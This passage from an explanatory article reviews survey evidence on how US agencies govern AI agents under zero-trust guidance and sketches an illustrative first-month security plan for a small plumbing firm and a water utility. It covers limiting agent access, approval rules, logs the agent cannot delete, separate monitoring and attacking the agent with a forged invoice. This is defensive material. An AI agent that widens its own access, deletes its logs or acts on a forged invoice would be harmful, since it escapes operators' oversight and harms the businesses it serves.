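Evidence on whether organisations follow the guidance is thin. Kovalsky cites a survey from May 2026 of 275 IT and security leaders in US civilian and defence agencies. The research company Market Connections conducted it, and Netskope, his employer, paid for it. He reports three results:

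- 11% said that AI was fully integrated into their zero trust design.
- 24% had high or complete visibility into AI interactions that run through APIs.
- 78% agreed that organisations should manage AI agents and tools within zero trust like other entities.

Kovalsky does not give the exact questions, so it is hard to tell what respondents meant by "high" visibility. He also writes of 11% "of agencies", although the survey counted people, some of whom may work for the same agency. If the sample was random, the 24% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A sponsor that sells monitoring tools benefits from a low figure, which is a reason for caution, but the figure may still be accurate.

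The survey took place in the month the guidance came out, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their practice in response. None of the three results measured how many agencies keep an inventory of their agents, although Kovalsky asserts that few could produce one on demand.

The National Law Review article cites a report by the consultancy Deloitte, according to which 23% of companies use agents today and 74% expect to use them at least moderately within two years. The figures don't cover access controls or monitoring, but they suggest that many companies will soon face questions about both for the first time.

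The binding rules may produce better data. M-26-14 requires agencies to report what percentage of their systems has reached each level of the maturity scale, though the government may not publish those reports. Nobody collects comparable figures on the May guidance.

### A first month for two operators

With more than 100 recommendations, the guidance looks too long for a small firm to apply. Two imaginary operators can help test this: the plumbing company with its booking agent, and a water utility whose agent drafts maintenance orders and buys spare parts. The plan and time estimates below are illustrative, and the agencies do not prescribe them.

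The deployment and operation phases, which the agencies address to operators, contain 60 practices. If the plumbing company's owner spent an hour on each, she would need 60 hours and would devote some of them to trust scores for agents. She can achieve most of the benefit in about ten:

| Week | Plumbing company | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what the agent can reach and remove what it does not need (2 hours) | Name a responsible manager, list the binding laws and contracts, and confirm that the agent cannot reach the control network |
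| 2 | Require approval for cancellations and block payments (2 hours) | Give the agent its own identity and send its logs to a separate server |
| 3 | Check that the mail and calendar services keep logs the agent cannot delete, and send the vendor some questions (2 hours) | Attack the agent with a forged invoice, and sort known flaws by CISA's four questions |
| 4 | Switch the agent off for a morning and take bookings by phone (4 hours) | Rehearse a failure with the night shift, and let management decide whether to continue |

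The plumbing company starts with access because that step costs nothing and limits the damage from every later mistake. The approval rule comes before the logs because logs only help after the damage is done. In the week 4 exercise, the company may discover that nobody remembers how to revoke the agent's token, which is better to learn before an attack than during one.

The owner leaves out attestation, independent monitors and approval by several agents, none of which she can build herself. In week 3, she asks the vendor about token storage, the agent's control over its own access, and notice of model changes.

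The utility needs closer to 30 working days, spread over several people. It begins with the law because its duties depend on where it operates and what the agent does. In the EU, national cybersecurity laws already cover water suppliers. Once its postponed date arrives, Article 15 of the AI Act would also cover an agent that served as a safety component in the water supply, but not one that buys spare parts.

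The US orders do not bind the utility, but it can borrow the logging periods from M-26-14: six months searchable and a year retrievable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to measure themselves against its logging guide. The four questions about flaws also work outside government, but the utility should be careful with the three-day deadline because a rushed update could stop a system that controls pumps. It may be safer to disconnect the affected part first and then test the update.

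The complaint about length is justified for the plumbing company only if the owner reads the document as a list to complete. Thirty pages is not much to read for a utility whose failure could leave a town without water. Choosing from an unranked list is harder, but the utility can leave that to its security staff, and it probably already has many of the 18 prerequisites in the appendix in place.

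After the first month, the plumbing company should repeat the first week's check every few months, since each new connector widens the agent's access. The utility still has to renegotiate its vendor contract, decide which purchases count as high-impact, and find out how many false alarms its monitoring produces before it lets the agent order anything without approval.
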